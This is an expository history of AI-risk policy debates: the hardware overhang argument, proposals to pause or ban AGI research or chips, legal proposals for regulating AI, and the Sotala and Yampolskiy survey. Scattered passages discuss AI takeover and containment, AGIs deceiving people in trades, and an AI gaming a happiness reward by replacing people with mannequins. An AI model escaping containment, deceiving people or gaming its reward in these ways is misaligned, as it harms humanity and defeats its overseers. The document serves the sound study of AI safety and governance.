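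*Hardware overhang*, an entry by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, defines the term as a situation where enough computers to run many powerful AI systems already exist by the time somebody writes the software. If the software comes first, the first systems will be very expensive and stay rare for a while.

Yudkowsky had argued in 2001 that better computers would let people build an AI without understanding it. The overhang argument instead concerns what happens once the AI exists. In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether AI would take off abruptly, focusing largely on how fast an AI could improve itself. With a large overhang, the takeoff could be abrupt even if the AI never improved its own design, because its owners could run it on more computers.

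### Early and late arrival

In the conference paper *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) started from a forecast that Hans Moravec, Vernor Vinge and others had made in various forms. The forecast was that computers more powerful than a human brain would become cheap within several decades and that programmers would produce human-level AI within two decades after that, so AI would probably reach human level before 2060.

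The second step was the doubtful one. In *Why early singularities are softer*, a summary of his talk, Sandberg (2010) wrote that computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but that AI had not become more intelligent to anything like the same degree. Better hardware had helped with chess, text processing and computer vision, though software improvements often seemed to bring bigger jumps. He suggested that AI depended on rare inventions and on experiments that had to be run one after another, so ten thousand people working for one year probably could not beat a thousand working for ten.

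Shulman and Sandberg then compared a future in which hardware is the last obstacle to AGI with one in which software is. If it is hardware, the first AGI will need about the largest computer its makers can afford, leaving little computing power for more copies, and any intelligence explosion can at first go only as fast as manufacturers add hardware. If it is software, computers will be powerful enough years before anyone knows how to build AGI, and the first one can immediately run in many copies or at high speed. They concluded that an early transition would be relatively gradual and a late one very sharp.

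In an abstract a few months later, Salamon (2011) emphasised speed. People think at a fixed rate, but an AI can move to any faster computer, so if software was what had delayed AI, the first one might think far faster than people from the start. In 2012 Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser used the term "computing overhang" in a paper where they also disputed Goertzel's AI nanny proposal. They stressed that copies of the first AGI might soon outnumber people.

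In Shulman and Sandberg's argument, AGI arrives late because nobody has found the right ideas, not because of a ban. A ban would produce the same overhang only if chips kept improving while it lasted, and it could give safety researchers time that an unexpected breakthrough would not.

### What a ten-year delay would do

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, cited a version of Moore's law in which the computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every 18 months, though he warned that nobody could count on this continuing. If the doubling time is *D* years and the delay lasts *T* years, the same money buys

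2^(*T* ÷ *D*)

times as much computing power at the end. For a ten-year delay and a doubling time of 1.5 years, this is 2^6.67, or about 102.

Suppose that without a delay, the first AGI would need a $100 million computer to run one copy at the speed of a human researcher. After a ten-year delay, the same budget would run 102 copies. If the program could use the extra power to think faster, its owners could instead run one copy at 102 times the speed, which would do a year's work in about three and a half days. Running one copy at human speed would take a computer costing just under $1 million, which many universities and small companies could afford.

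But computers would improve at least as much over the decade without the delay. If AGI had arrived at the start, $100 million would still run at least 102 copies by the end. The number would have grown from one over ten years, giving people time to get used to AGI and learn from it while it was still scarce.

Suppose that AGI becomes dangerous when one project can run 50 copies, and that budgets stay at $100 million. The last two columns of the table show the time between the first AGI and the fiftieth copy.

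| Doubling time | Copies for $100 million after a ten-year delay | Cost of one copy after the delay | Warning with no delay | Warning with a ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1,024 | $98,000 | 5.6 years | none |
| 1.5 years | 102 | $984,000 | 8.5 years | none |
| 2 years | 32 | $3.1 million | 11.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 3 years | 10 | $9.9 million | 16.9 years | 6.9 years |
| 5 years | 4 | $25 million | 28.2 years | 18.2 years |

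With an 18-month doubling time, a ten-year delay postpones the danger by only a year and a half, from 8.5 years after the start to ten, and leaves no warning. A five-year delay is worse still, because it cuts the warning from 8.5 years to 3.5 without postponing the danger.

These figures rest on two assumptions that favour the overhang argument. The first is that early AGIs would do nothing to speed up research on chips or software, although people who worried about an intelligence explosion feared that they would. The second is that one copy is harmless. If the first copy could decide the outcome for everyone, as Yudkowsky believed, there would be no warning period to lose, and a ten-year delay would gain the full ten years.

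### Slowing the chips instead

The size of the overhang depends on the length of the delay divided by hardware's doubling time, so people can shrink it by slowing hardware progress as well as by speeding up software development. If the doubling time rises from 1.5 to 3 years, the overhang after ten years falls from 102-fold to tenfold, the same reduction as halving the delay.

Sandberg wrote in 2010 that researchers could try to remove the obstacles in AI software early, but he presumed this would be very hard, since somebody would already have done it if it were easy. He wrote that they could instead speed up the copying of human minds into computers by working on brain scanning and neuroscience. Institutions could also prepare for a late breakthrough through limits on arms races and "perhaps even deliberate slowing of Moore's law", although he asked who would want to do that.

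Bostrom concluded that faster hardware progress was undesirable, because he thought it would bring machine intelligence sooner and leave less time to work out how to control it. He shared Yudkowsky's worry that it would let people build an AI by brute force. He added that rapid progress in chips creates an overhang even when nobody delays the software, because programmers have less time to exploit each generation of computers before the next one arrives. By the time they find an approach that works, the hardware may be far more powerful than that approach requires.

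A large overhang would make an AI harder to contain, since it would need to take over fewer processors to become superintelligent. It would also reduce the advantage large projects get from buying bigger computers, and Bostrom thought this reduction could be dangerous if large projects were more likely to solve the control problem. One possible benefit he saw was that a faster transition would be more likely to produce a singleton, which could prevent conflict afterwards. On balance he judged faster hardware progress undesirable for humanity as a whole, but he thought people could do little about its pace and advised them to concentrate on other things.

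Bostrom therefore did not use the overhang as a reason to hurry AGI. Elsewhere in the book he considered postponing all technological development by a decade. He thought another decade in the present state of the world would add only a very minor existential risk, while the extra preparation might significantly reduce later risks. A general slowdown would slow chips as well as AI, so it would not build up an overhang.

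*Slowing Moore's Law*, the essay described earlier, presents hardware as easier to influence. It describes how regulating chip factories could delay brain emulation, which Sandberg wanted to arrive early to avoid a sharp transition later.

In *Superintelligence 27*, part of a 2015 online reading group on Bostrom's book, Kenzi Amodei thought he was probably right about hardware but questioned his view that the risks of waiting are low. She pointed out that astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but have seen no sign of another civilisation, which suggests that something usually stops life from spreading through space. An AI that destroyed its makers and colonised the galaxy would be as visible as the makers would have been, so such an AI is probably not the obstacle. Amodei inferred that people should worry more about dangers that come before AI, which would make slowing down riskier. The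 inference is weak if the obstacle lies in the past, for example if life rarely begins.

### When a halt would build up an overhang

The figure of 102 applies only if software is the last missing piece when the halt begins. If, without a halt, programmers would have known how to write an AGI eight years before anyone could afford a computer to run it, a ten-year halt on software would delay AGI by only two years. Chips would then have only two extra years to improve, giving an overhang of about 2.5-fold.

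The argument also requires chips to keep improving at the same rate when AI research stops. This was a reasonable assumption in 2010, when people bought most advanced chips for other purposes. By 2023, when AI Impacts published *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, AI was one of the major markets for graphics processors and the only market for TPUs, which are chips designed for AI. A halt would therefore reduce the reward for developing better chips. *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an essay from August 2023, makes the same point about factories, engineering tools and the number of people who enter the field. It takes the shortage of AI chips at the time as a sign that manufacturers were cautious about expanding even during a boom, and expects them to be more cautious if their largest customers stopped buying.

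A reader replied that Nvidia, the main maker of these chips, also sells to video game players, and that companies would keep buying chips to run existing models. The same reader calculated that after a three-year pause, the largest training run could be effectively about 32,000 times as big as before, by multiplying a 64-fold improvement in chips, a 64-fold improvement in algorithms and an eightfold rise in spending. The figure for chips assumes three new generations in three years, each four times as good as the last, but Nvidia had released the two generations in the reader's example two years apart. At that pace, chips would improve eightfold in three years. If algorithms did the same and spending still rose eightfold, the largest run would be effectively 512 times as big. That is still a large jump, but a pause strict enough to stop AGI would probably hold back algorithms and spending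 too.

Finally, AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a limit on the computing power used in training leads to rapid progress later only if people abruptly remove or evade it, and if laboratories can then catch up with where they would have been. Catching up takes practice, since a very large training run goes better when the same team did one a tenth of the size the year before. Governments could also raise the limit in stages. If they doubled it every six months after a ten-year halt, laboratories would need more than three years to use up a 102-fold overhang.

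The risk of sudden evasion is harder to dismiss. A group that secretly broke the ban in its tenth year would have all the accumulated hardware and no reason to use it gradually. Restricting chips as well as software would reduce this danger, as would monitoring large computing centres.

### Whether other technologies show the pattern

AI Impacts looked for examples of overhang, in which an outside event had stopped progress in a technology while its most important input kept improving. Its researcher examined several hundred graphs and found no good example. The closest was the land speed record. The Second World War interrupted attempts on it in 1939, and significant progress did not resume until 1963. Drivers then raised the record rapidly for two years in cars with jet engines, which engineers had developed for aircraft in the meantime. Speeds still did not quite return to the earlier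 trend, and another pause followed.

Optical cables and particle accelerators also grew rapidly after pauses, but technical difficulties caused those pauses, so they do not show what happens after a ban. In the LessWrong discussion of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, the researcher kept the same conclusion but added that something similar might have happened to the United States Navy between the world wars, though not to the other great powers' navies.

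AI Impacts suggested that governments seldom lift restrictions completely. Scientists stopped experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed them under strict guidelines after a conference in 1975. A ban can also drive away investors and students, who may not come back when it ends.

This is useful evidence that a pause does not normally produce an overhang, but it cannot rule one out for AI. Few technologies have been completely banned and then had the ban completely repealed, and hardly any depend on an input that improves a hundredfold in ten years. A reader of AI Impacts similarly objected that the obstacle for most technologies is research on the technology itself, while for AI it might be computing power, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not AI research pauses.

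Chess gives some support to the idea that powerful software can arrive long after the hardware it needs. According to *Measuring hardware overhang*, the modern program Stockfish can play as well on a 1994 personal computer as Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Better algorithms were worth about a hundredfold increase in computing power, or ten years of progress in chips. But programmers found those improvements over many years, so chess did not have the sudden change that an overhang is supposed to cause.

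### An overhang without a delay

Yudkowsky's 2001 analysis favoured building Friendly AI soon after computers became powerful enough, but he now rejects the overhang as a reason to hurry. In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, published on the website for their 2025 book, he and Nate Soares write that racing would be suicidal because nobody is close to knowing how to make AIs care about what their designers want, and building more AIs sooner does not solve that problem. They also doubt that keeping hardware fully occupied would make progress gradual. An AI that needed a large share of the world's computers might discover algorithms and chip designs that soon led to a thousand AIs, each thinking thousands of times faster than people.

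They add that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used the argument in 2023 to justify moving quickly and then rushed to build far more computing hardware. Altman's conduct does not refute the argument, but anyone who fears an overhang has a reason to oppose that expansion.

Modern AI also needs much more computing power to train than to run. A reader of AI Impacts estimated that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 graphics processors, and that one copy could probably run on about eight. On those figures, the machines used for training could run about 1,250 copies as soon as training ended. An AGI built in the same way would have an overhang of that size even if nobody had delayed its development.

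## Legal scholarship and literature surveys (2004–2015)

Most of the arguments about a halt came from a few small institutes, their friends and their critics, and academic lawyers had hardly considered the subject. In *Accelerating AI* (2010), the Northwestern University law professor John McGinnis noted that AI had received little attention in legal scholarship, and the one article he picked out was about whether an AI could serve as a trustee. The few lawyers who wrote about restricting advanced AI between 2004 and 2015 disagreed widely about what the law could do.

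### Proposals from four lawyers

Richard Posner, a US federal appeals judge, published *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* in 2004. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, he thought that dedicated work on the danger from AGI could wait, but that people should gather more information in the meantime. He also proposed a law under which a federal board would review research projects in dangerous fields and forbid any that created an undue risk to human survival, so he evidently did not think prohibition was hopeless. But an American board could not stop research abroad, and to judge an AI project it would need the kind of information he thought people still had to gather.

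McGinnis argued that relinquishing AI would require specific legal prohibitions, which he was certain would be ineffective, "at least under current technology and current geopolitics". If the United States gave up AI alone, rogue states would have more reason to develop it. A worldwide agreement would face the same obstacles as nuclear disarmament, and Iran and North Korea had shown that those were very hard to overcome. He expected a ban on AI to be much harder to verify than one on nuclear weapons, because there were many routes to human-level AI and people could do the research in a garage.

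He also rejected Joy's proposal that scientists should take an oath. Many would refuse because they did not share Joy's fears, and governments would not let their own scientists honour an oath that weakened national defence. Industry would offer large rewards for breaking it. Even scientists who wanted to comply could not tell which discoveries would eventually lead to dangerous AI.

McGinnis wanted the government to pay for research on Friendly AI instead. Like Yudkowsky, he thought it was a mistake to expect machines to have human motives, and saw indifference to human welfare as the more realistic danger. But he considered indifference much easier to cure than malevolence, because programmers could make the AI weigh human values in its decisions. The Singularity Institute thought programming an AI to do that was extremely difficult.

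He conceded that the government did not know enough to write requirements for a Friendly AI project, or even to define the final goal clearly enough to offer a prize for reaching it. He therefore suggested grants like those of the National Institutes of Health, the American agency for medical research. Panels of computer and cognitive scientists would choose projects that advanced AI and included appropriate safeguards. The programme would start small and grow if it worked. He hoped that Friendly AI, given a head start, could help prevent the dangers of other kinds of AI.

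The grants would have sped up AI development as well as making it safer. McGinnis welcomed this, because he expected AI to help governments judge the risks and benefits of nanotechnology, biotechnology and other new fields. His faith in the panels weakens his case against regulation. If scientists can tell which projects have appropriate safeguards, a government could ask the same scientists which projects to license. Licensing would miss hidden projects, but a grant programme would miss them too.

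Grant Wilson's *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law* (2013) argued for a binding treaty on bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI. Wilson agreed with McGinnis that restrictions in only some countries would push the work into others. His example was Richard Seed, an American physicist who threatened to clone a human in Mexico or Japan if the United States banned cloning. McGinnis saw the need for worldwide agreement as a reason to abandon prohibition, but Wilson concluded that countries should negotiate a treaty that covered them all.

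Under Wilson's treaty, a body of scientists, lawyers, officials and representatives of the public would decide whether there were "reasonable grounds for concern" about a technology. If it found them, every member state would have to regulate the work or prohibit it until researchers knew more about the risk. Developers might have to address the concern before continuing. If nobody could estimate the probability of a disaster, the body could still require inexpensive precautions against the worst case. States could overrule the body by a majority or two-thirds vote.

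Wilson also wanted special courts for such disputes, because of how existing courts had treated attempts to stop the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Opponents feared it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, but an American appeals court found the danger too speculative to give the plaintiff a right to sue. Wilson pointed out that almost any unlikely catastrophe would fail this test, however many people it might kill. He also objected that scientists at CERN, which runs the accelerator, had written almost all the reports on its safety. He wanted judges who understood science and who could, in some cases, require developers to show that a risk was acceptable.

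The treaty would have required laboratories to register and scientists to report colleagues who broke the rules, much as American lawyers must. These measures work best on people willing to comply. Wilson noted that the Obama administration, like its predecessor, had opposed adding inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. He also cited Iran's nuclear programme to show how hard it is to regulate a powerful technology with peaceful uses. His failsafe for superintelligent AI with control over weapons would help only if the AI could not get round it, and Yudkowsky had rejected safeguards of that kind in 2001.

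Seth Baum, who led the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, recalled in *Meet The Team Tuesdays* that Wilson's paper had reminded him of the better parts of Posner's book. Wilson joined the institute after writing the paper. *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies* (Wilson and Baum, 2013), a shorter version of the paper for general readers, considered which organisation might be responsible for the treaty. The copy on the IEET website suggests that a new international body might be best, partly because AI seemed to fall outside the mandate of the United Nations Environment Programme. More recently, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), in the *Michigan Journal of International Law*, argues that states have an international obligation to regulate AI, and that existing rules deal with narrower problems such as privacy and consumer safety.

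Matthew Scherer finished the first version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* in May 2015. He discussed the public risks of AI in general and thought its unusual features made it hard to regulate (Scherer 2015). IEET's *Is effective regulation of AI possible* divides his case into three parts: AI is hard to define, its harms are hard to deal with afterwards, and its development is hard to control beforehand. For example, if an autonomous system does something its makers could not foresee, it is hard for a court to decide who caused the harm.

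Scherer proposed to regulate AI indirectly, through liability rules. Developers would have limited liability for systems that a public agency had certified as safe, while sellers of uncertified systems would face stricter liability. This would give companies a reason to be careful without a ban. But it works only if victims can sue and companies can pay, and nobody could sue if an AI killed everyone. Scherer's plan therefore suits ordinary accidents much better than the danger that worried the Singularity Institute.

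### What McGinnis and Wilson took from the Singularity Institute

Of these four lawyers, McGinnis came closest to the institute's view that a ban was futile, but his footnotes show that he did not rely on the institute for that argument. He cited works on North Korea and nuclear non-proliferation for the comparison with nuclear weapons, and Joy's essay for the oath. He used *Creating Friendly AI* mainly to explain what Friendly AI was, why people should not expect machines to have human motives, and why an AI might be indifferent to people.

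But he knew the institute's position, since he wrote in another footnote that it also considered relinquishment infeasible, and that he differed from it because it seemed to want the government to stay out of the matter. His agreement is therefore not fully independent, although he gave some reasons that the institute had not emphasised, such as the benefit to the world of American military power. He provided no footnote for the claim that mattered most to his argument, that people could do AI research in a garage.

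Wilson relied on the institute more heavily and came to the opposite conclusion about policy. He accepted much of its account of the danger but not its judgement about treaties. He cited its web pages and Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter for what the Singularity was and how AI might go wrong. He also supported his warning about an arms race by quoting the institute's 2010 summary, which had dismissed a treaty as difficult to enforce.

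### Chalmers on choosing not to build it

The philosopher David Chalmers, who discussed the intelligence explosion at West Point, treated the decision not to build AGI as a serious possibility. In 2010 he set out the argument for the explosion in steps, from human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Each step holds only "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using an ability they have.

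Some defeaters are situational, such as a war, a nanotechnological accident or an energy shortage. Others are motivational. People might become disinclined to build AI as the event drew closer, or somebody might actively prevent it by legal, financial or military means. Motivational defeaters could also arise after the first AI was built. Its makers might design it not to want successors, or it might realise that creating a more intelligent rival was against its own interests.

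Chalmers thought that if anything prevented an intelligence explosion, it would most likely be a motivational defeater, but he considered it far from obvious that such a defeater would arise. He doubted that active prevention could succeed indefinitely, and expected competition to push developers towards ignoring safety constraints. A single AI that greatly valued making more intelligent AIs might be enough to start the explosion, although he argued that other advanced AIs might be able to stop it if they already existed.

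Vinge had written in 1993 that if the Singularity could happen, it would. Chalmers showed only what people and machines would be able to do, and left open whether motives and politics would lead them to do it. He also doubted that prevention could last forever, but that has little bearing on a ban of 20 or 50 years.

### The Sotala and Yampolskiy survey

The fullest academic review of the options in this period came from Kaj Sotala of MIRI and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. They completed a first version in 2013, and the journal *Physica Scripta* published it online in December 2014. Sotala and Yampolskiy divided the proposed responses to AGI risk into three classes:

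- *societal proposals*, which concern what governments, researchers and the public should do;
- *external constraints*, which restrict an AGI from outside, for example by confining it to an isolated computer or having other AGIs watch it;
- *internal constraints*, which are features of its design, such as good goals or a limit to answering questions.

They thought a solution had to ensure that most AGIs, perhaps nearly all, were either safe or unable to do considerable harm. They considered five kinds of societal proposal.

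**Do nothing.** Sotala and Yampolskiy thought that ignoring the risk required confidence in at least one of four claims: AGI is very remote, it poses no major risk, very little useful work can be done yet, or it would not matter if AGIs destroyed humanity. They rejected all four. Experts disagreed so much about when AGI would arrive that nobody could be confident it was near or far. They compared AGI risk with the risk from asteroids, which people think worth studying even though the chance of a civilisation-threatening impact is only about 0.1 per cent per century, assuming one every 100,000 years. Early research could also show that some designs were unsafe before companies had invested heavily in them.

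**Integrate AGIs into society.** Robin Hanson thought people should worry less about what AGIs wanted and more about whether they would obey the law and respect human property. Humans might then live on their accumulated wealth, as retired people do. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that AGIs could respect property rights and still trick people into a series of ruinous trades. The benefits of trade would not necessarily protect humans either. Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924, because engines had reduced the value of their work below the cost of their feed.

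They concluded that integration would need AGIs with good values to enforce the rules on the others, and that it would fail if a few AGIs gained power very quickly. They thought it better to concentrate on learning to build safe AGIs, since people would have to do that anyway and a good enough design might work even in a rapid takeoff. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, an article for the *Virginia Law Review*, has since examined how law could reduce conflict between humans and AIs with different goals. It describes existing legal institutions as unprepared for AGI.

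The **regulate research** category included Posner's board, McGinnis's grants and Wilson's treaty. Sotala and Yampolskiy called Wilson's treaty possibly the most detailed proposal for regulating AGI up to then. Yampolskiy had also proposed university review boards, like those that oversee medical research, with powers ranging from supervision to a complete ban.

The survey lists many obstacles. Nobody had found a clear line between AGI and more limited AI, so it was hard to say what a law should cover. Researchers who thought the fears were exaggerated might follow only the letter of the rules, and industries would lobby to weaken them. The economist James Miller feared that a country losing an AGI race might start a nuclear war to stop its rival. Sotala and Yampolskiy cited Miller and McGinnis for the claim that AGI would be harder to detect than nuclear weapons, but McGinnis had given no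 source for his remark about the garage.

Timing was a further problem. Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt had suggested that governments might act only after an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that made the possibility of AGI obvious to everyone. AGI might then arrive before governments could finish negotiating a treaty. The speed-up could catch people out because it might be modest at first and then sharp as machines took over more of the research. If machines did their share almost instantly, only the human share would take time. Research would then go twice as fast when machines did half the work, which might not seem alarming, and 100 times as fast when they did 99 per cent.

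Sotala and Yampolskiy were nevertheless "generally supportive of regulation". They observed that states had successfully regulated many technologies internationally, and they thought an AGI arms race was one of the worst possible outcomes. They did not know which form of regulation would work best, but they included regulation among their most promising proposals for the medium term. One of them worked at the institute, but their view was more favourable than its brief dismissal of a treaty in 2010.

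People might keep up with AGIs by enhancing their own minds. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought the most promising method was to copy human minds into computers, where researchers could study and modify them more easily than living brains. A trustworthy group of copied researchers might think much faster than everyone else and gain time to solve the safety problem. But AGI might come first, since building an intelligent machine could be easier than copying a brain, just as building an aircraft is easier than enlarging a bird. Competition among copied minds might also favour those that cared little about being deleted. Sotala and Yampolskiy expected AGIs to outperform copied minds eventually, so they saw copying as a possible way to gain time.

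Sotala and Yampolskiy did not think relinquishing AGI was viable. They thought it had most of the problems of regulation, to a greater degree. They found no case in which people had permanently given up a general, multi-use technology like AGI, and no theoretical reason to expect that people could.

They discussed several precedents for giving up a technology that the writer Bill McKibben had offered, including China's withdrawal from seafaring in the 1400s and Japan's from firearms in the 1600s. They replied that China now has a navy and that Japan fought in the Second World War, which shows that neither country gave up the technology permanently. But if McKibben's account is right, both countries held back for a very long time, and a much shorter delay could have been valuable for AGI safety. Their point about bans on the pesticide DDT and on ozone-destroying chemicals is stronger, because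 those products had reasonable substitutes and AGI probably does not.

The survey distinguishes relinquishment from regulation largely by whether AGI is given up "for good". Sotala and Yampolskiy classed Wilson's treaty as regulation because it would have allowed experts to trigger a worldwide prohibition only until researchers understood the risk better. Their verdict against relinquishment therefore applies to giving up AGI forever, and the regulation they supported could include a temporary ban.

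## The dissenters who wanted AGI research restricted (2000–2013)

In the thirteen years after Joy called for restraint, a handful of other writers proposed limits on AI research or on the computers it needed. Some of their plans were much more specific than his. The most persistent of these writers was Bill Hibbard, the University of Wisconsin scientist who accused the Singularity Institute of neglecting politics and argued with its staff on and off for nine years.

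### Hibbard's case for public control

In May 2003 Hibbard compared prohibiting AI, leaving it alone and regulating it, and called regulation the best of a set of bad alternatives. He thought prohibition was technically impossible, because the only sure way to stop outlaw projects was to stop technological progress worldwide. He also thought voters would never leave AI alone once machines began to show real intelligence, and he put the chance that unregulated AI would be unsafe at close to 100 per cent.

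Hibbard worried mainly about who would own the machines. He expected individual researchers to make the breakthroughs, but he thought the most powerful AIs would run on computers costing $5 billion, not on a researcher's $5,000 desktop. The corporations and governments that owned those computers would build their own goals, such as profit or military power, into the AIs. He wanted a strong public movement to force through regulation and an agency to enforce it, much as the law already restrained companies that made dangerous cars or polluted rivers. He also wanted the public to monitor the people who taught young AIs, and the authorities to screen those people as they would anyone who controls major weapons.

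Yudkowsky replied that the danger was somebody destroying the world by accident, since few people want to do it on purpose. He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI chosen values could give it fair ones, so there was "nothing to fight over". He thought a developer who tried to build in a company's narrow goals probably did not understand AI well enough to avoid a catastrophe. He agreed with Hibbard that the largest computers were the most dangerous, but his reason, which he had given in 2001, was that they might let people create AI without understanding it.

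That reason supports regulation better than Yudkowsky acknowledged. Officials would not need to judge an AI's morality to enforce a law that restricted who could run the largest computers.

### The draft regulation of 2003

Later that month Hibbard answered Yudkowsky's challenge to name one enforceable regulation. He admitted that he had no experience of law or politics, but he drafted a rule. It required any learning machine capable of at least 10¹⁵ operations a second to have human happiness as its only initial source of reward. Experts in human behaviour would train the machine to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. The speed threshold was a guess, meant to exclude intelligence well above the human level. Ordinary programs that needed more power could apply for an exemption and accept inspections.

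Hibbard described a strict and a milder way to enforce the rule. Under the strict version, only a government project like the Manhattan Project could build learning machines above the limit. He pointed out that although chips were everywhere, few factories made them, so manufacturers could design each powerful chip to detect when it was working in a large cluster and shut down unless the cluster had an inspection certificate. This would apply to chips with a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of the limit (10¹² or 10¹¹ operations a second), and manufacturers would perhaps sell them only to inspected computing centres. Police would recruit informers among AI experts, and treaties would set up international inspectors. The milder version would also license private projects, but inspectors would work inside the design teams and designers would have to prove that they complied.

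The limit would not have stopped any research at the time. Hibbard's example of the kind of facility where machine intelligence would probably first appear ran at 4 × 10¹³ operations per second, a twenty-fifth of the limit. He was content with this because he thought real AI was decades away and that regulating early experiments would do more harm than good.

He also answered the argument that rules would hold back careful projects and let careless ones win. He argued that having to hide computers, staff and network connections would hold back secret projects too, while cooperating projects could draw on the resources of a government that spent $2.3 trillion a year. This was a plausible reason to doubt Yudkowsky's warning of 2001. He was less confident about countries that refused to regulate, which he called "a disturbing problem". He also listed events that could defeat his plan, such as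 a project needing only 10¹¹ operations a second, or Saddam Hussein buying a million PlayStation 2 consoles and hiring AI designers to use them.

Yudkowsky criticized the goal the rule would impose. He argued that an AI rewarded for signs of happiness could satisfy its goal with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins", and that it would seem to work until it had the power to replace people with them. He also thought Congress could not understand how little it knew. Hibbard answered that an intelligent machine would learn what really makes people happy, just as he would never think of replacing his wife with a doll and a tape recording.

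Yudkowsky had the stronger argument in this exchange. A machine rewarded only for smiles could know that people would hate to be replaced and still replace them. But neither of his objections applies to the limit on computing power, the chip controls or the inspections, which a legislature could adopt without Hibbard's clause about happiness. Twenty years later, Aguirre's *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2023) made hard limits on computation the first step in a plan to prevent superhuman AI.

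Hibbard later questioned whether the institute's own plan could work without politics. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), he found it hard to imagine the institute reaching AGI before Google, IBM, Microsoft, the Japanese government or the US Department of Defense, and he expected the American government to take over the project if it did. He cited the case of George Davida, a Wisconsin computer scientist. The government had tried to suppress Davida's work on an encryption device after he applied for a patent in 1977.

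In *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2006), Hibbard asked whether the institute meant to build AI first and take over the world before governments could react, and if not, who except a government would enforce its design. In Yudkowsky's proposals for a Sysop and for Coherent Extrapolated Volition, the AI itself would do the enforcing, which suggests an answer close to the first possibility. That would hardly have reassured Hibbard, whose main concern was democratic control.

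### McKibben and the cultural case for stopping

The American environmental writer Bill McKibben objected to the transhumanist project in his book *Enough* (2003). He wrote mostly about genetic engineering, but he also discussed robotics and nanotechnology. He thought people in rich countries already had enough technology, and that going much further would take away the effort and limits that give human life its meaning. Drawing on his own marathon running, he argued that a runner with engineered genes might go faster, but the achievement would no longer be the runner's. McKibben wanted societies to choose a stopping point democratically. He would have allowed gene therapy for sick people, but not changes their children would inherit.

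Even a perfectly Friendly AI would be a loss by McKibben's standards if it did everything better than people, so the Singularity Institute could not answer him by making AI safe. Bostrom took up this kind of objection in a 2005 paper on human dignity, which counted McKibben among the "bioconservatives". He defended human enhancement, arguing that people could change themselves greatly and still have dignity, but did not discuss whether societies could stop AI. McKibben offered historical precedents for stopping, which Sotala and Yampolskiy later judged inadequate for a permanent halt.

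### De Garis and the war over AGI

Hugo de Garis (2001) predicted in *The Artilect War* that humanity would fight over whether to build AGI. De Garis, an Australian-born researcher who built "artificial brains" from networks of simulated neurons, published the finished book in 2005. He used the word *artilect* for a machine trillions of trillions of times as intelligent as a person. He called those who wanted to build artilects Cosmists and their opponents Terrans.

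Terrans would demand a worldwide ban on machines above a certain level of intelligence. Cosmists would refuse, because they would see building artilects as almost a religious duty. Terrans could not defeat a finished artilect, so they would have to attack the Cosmists before anyone built one, and the Cosmists would prepare for the attack. In a conference version of *The Artilect War*, de Garis estimated how many people would die by extending a graph of deaths in major wars. About 1 million people died in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second. From this trend he predicted billions of deaths late in the twenty-first century.

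De Garis took both sides. He wrote "Deep down, I'm a Cosmist", and thought it would be a cosmic tragedy if humanity never built artilects. In public he called himself a Terran, because he wanted people to have the chance to stop researchers like him. But he was warning about a future decision, and was not yet asking anyone to restrict AI research. He thought it was too early to stop, and he kept working. By 2008 he was directing a four-year, 3-million-yuan project in China to build an artificial brain from 15,000 neural modules.

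The graph is poor evidence, since three earlier wars cannot show that people will fight a fourth over AI. When he asked his audiences to vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk of extinction, they usually divided somewhere between 60–40 in favor and 60–40 against. People who attend such lectures are not typical voters, but the result casts some doubt on Max More's assumption that hardly anyone would agree to give up AI. If half the public opposed AI, a democracy might restrict it, but might also have to enforce the restriction against the other half.

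De Garis thought there would be no war if machines went from the first signs of intelligence to explosive growth in less than five years, because the Terrans would not have time to organise. He expected the transition to take at least ten. Hibbard also expected years or decades of warning, and both men wanted to settle the question of restriction when machines became visibly intelligent. Yudkowsky thought the change could be very fast. If he was right, their restrictions would come too late, which is as much an argument for restricting AI earlier as for giving up on restriction.

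### Berglas and a ban on faster computers

In *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)* (2008), Anthony Berglas agreed with the institute that nobody could stop people from writing AI software. He thought that as the technology matured, a small team of clever programmers anywhere in the world could complete it. But powerful chips need enormous investment, specialised machinery and large teams, so he proposed making it illegal to produce faster ones. Governments already controlled nuclear fuel in this way, and Berglas thought people were still alive because the fuel is so hard to make.

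Berglas feared that existing computers might already be powerful enough to match a human brain. Computers could understand speech almost as well as people, and he estimated that this task occupies more than 0.01 per cent of the brain. A machine 10,000 times as fast as a desktop computer should therefore match a whole brain. Banning faster chips would not be enough, because criminals could get that much power by secretly controlling 10,000 home computers over the internet. Ideally, he wanted to destroy existing processors and return to machines like those of 1990, which were a thousand times weaker but could still run word processors and spreadsheets. Matching a brain would then take about 10 million computers.

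He also thought AGI software might be surprisingly simple. By his rough calculation, the genetic differences that make people more intelligent than chimpanzees might amount to only 0.01 megabytes of data. If so, a few insights could suddenly produce AGI, which makes limiting hardware more attractive than waiting for warning signs.

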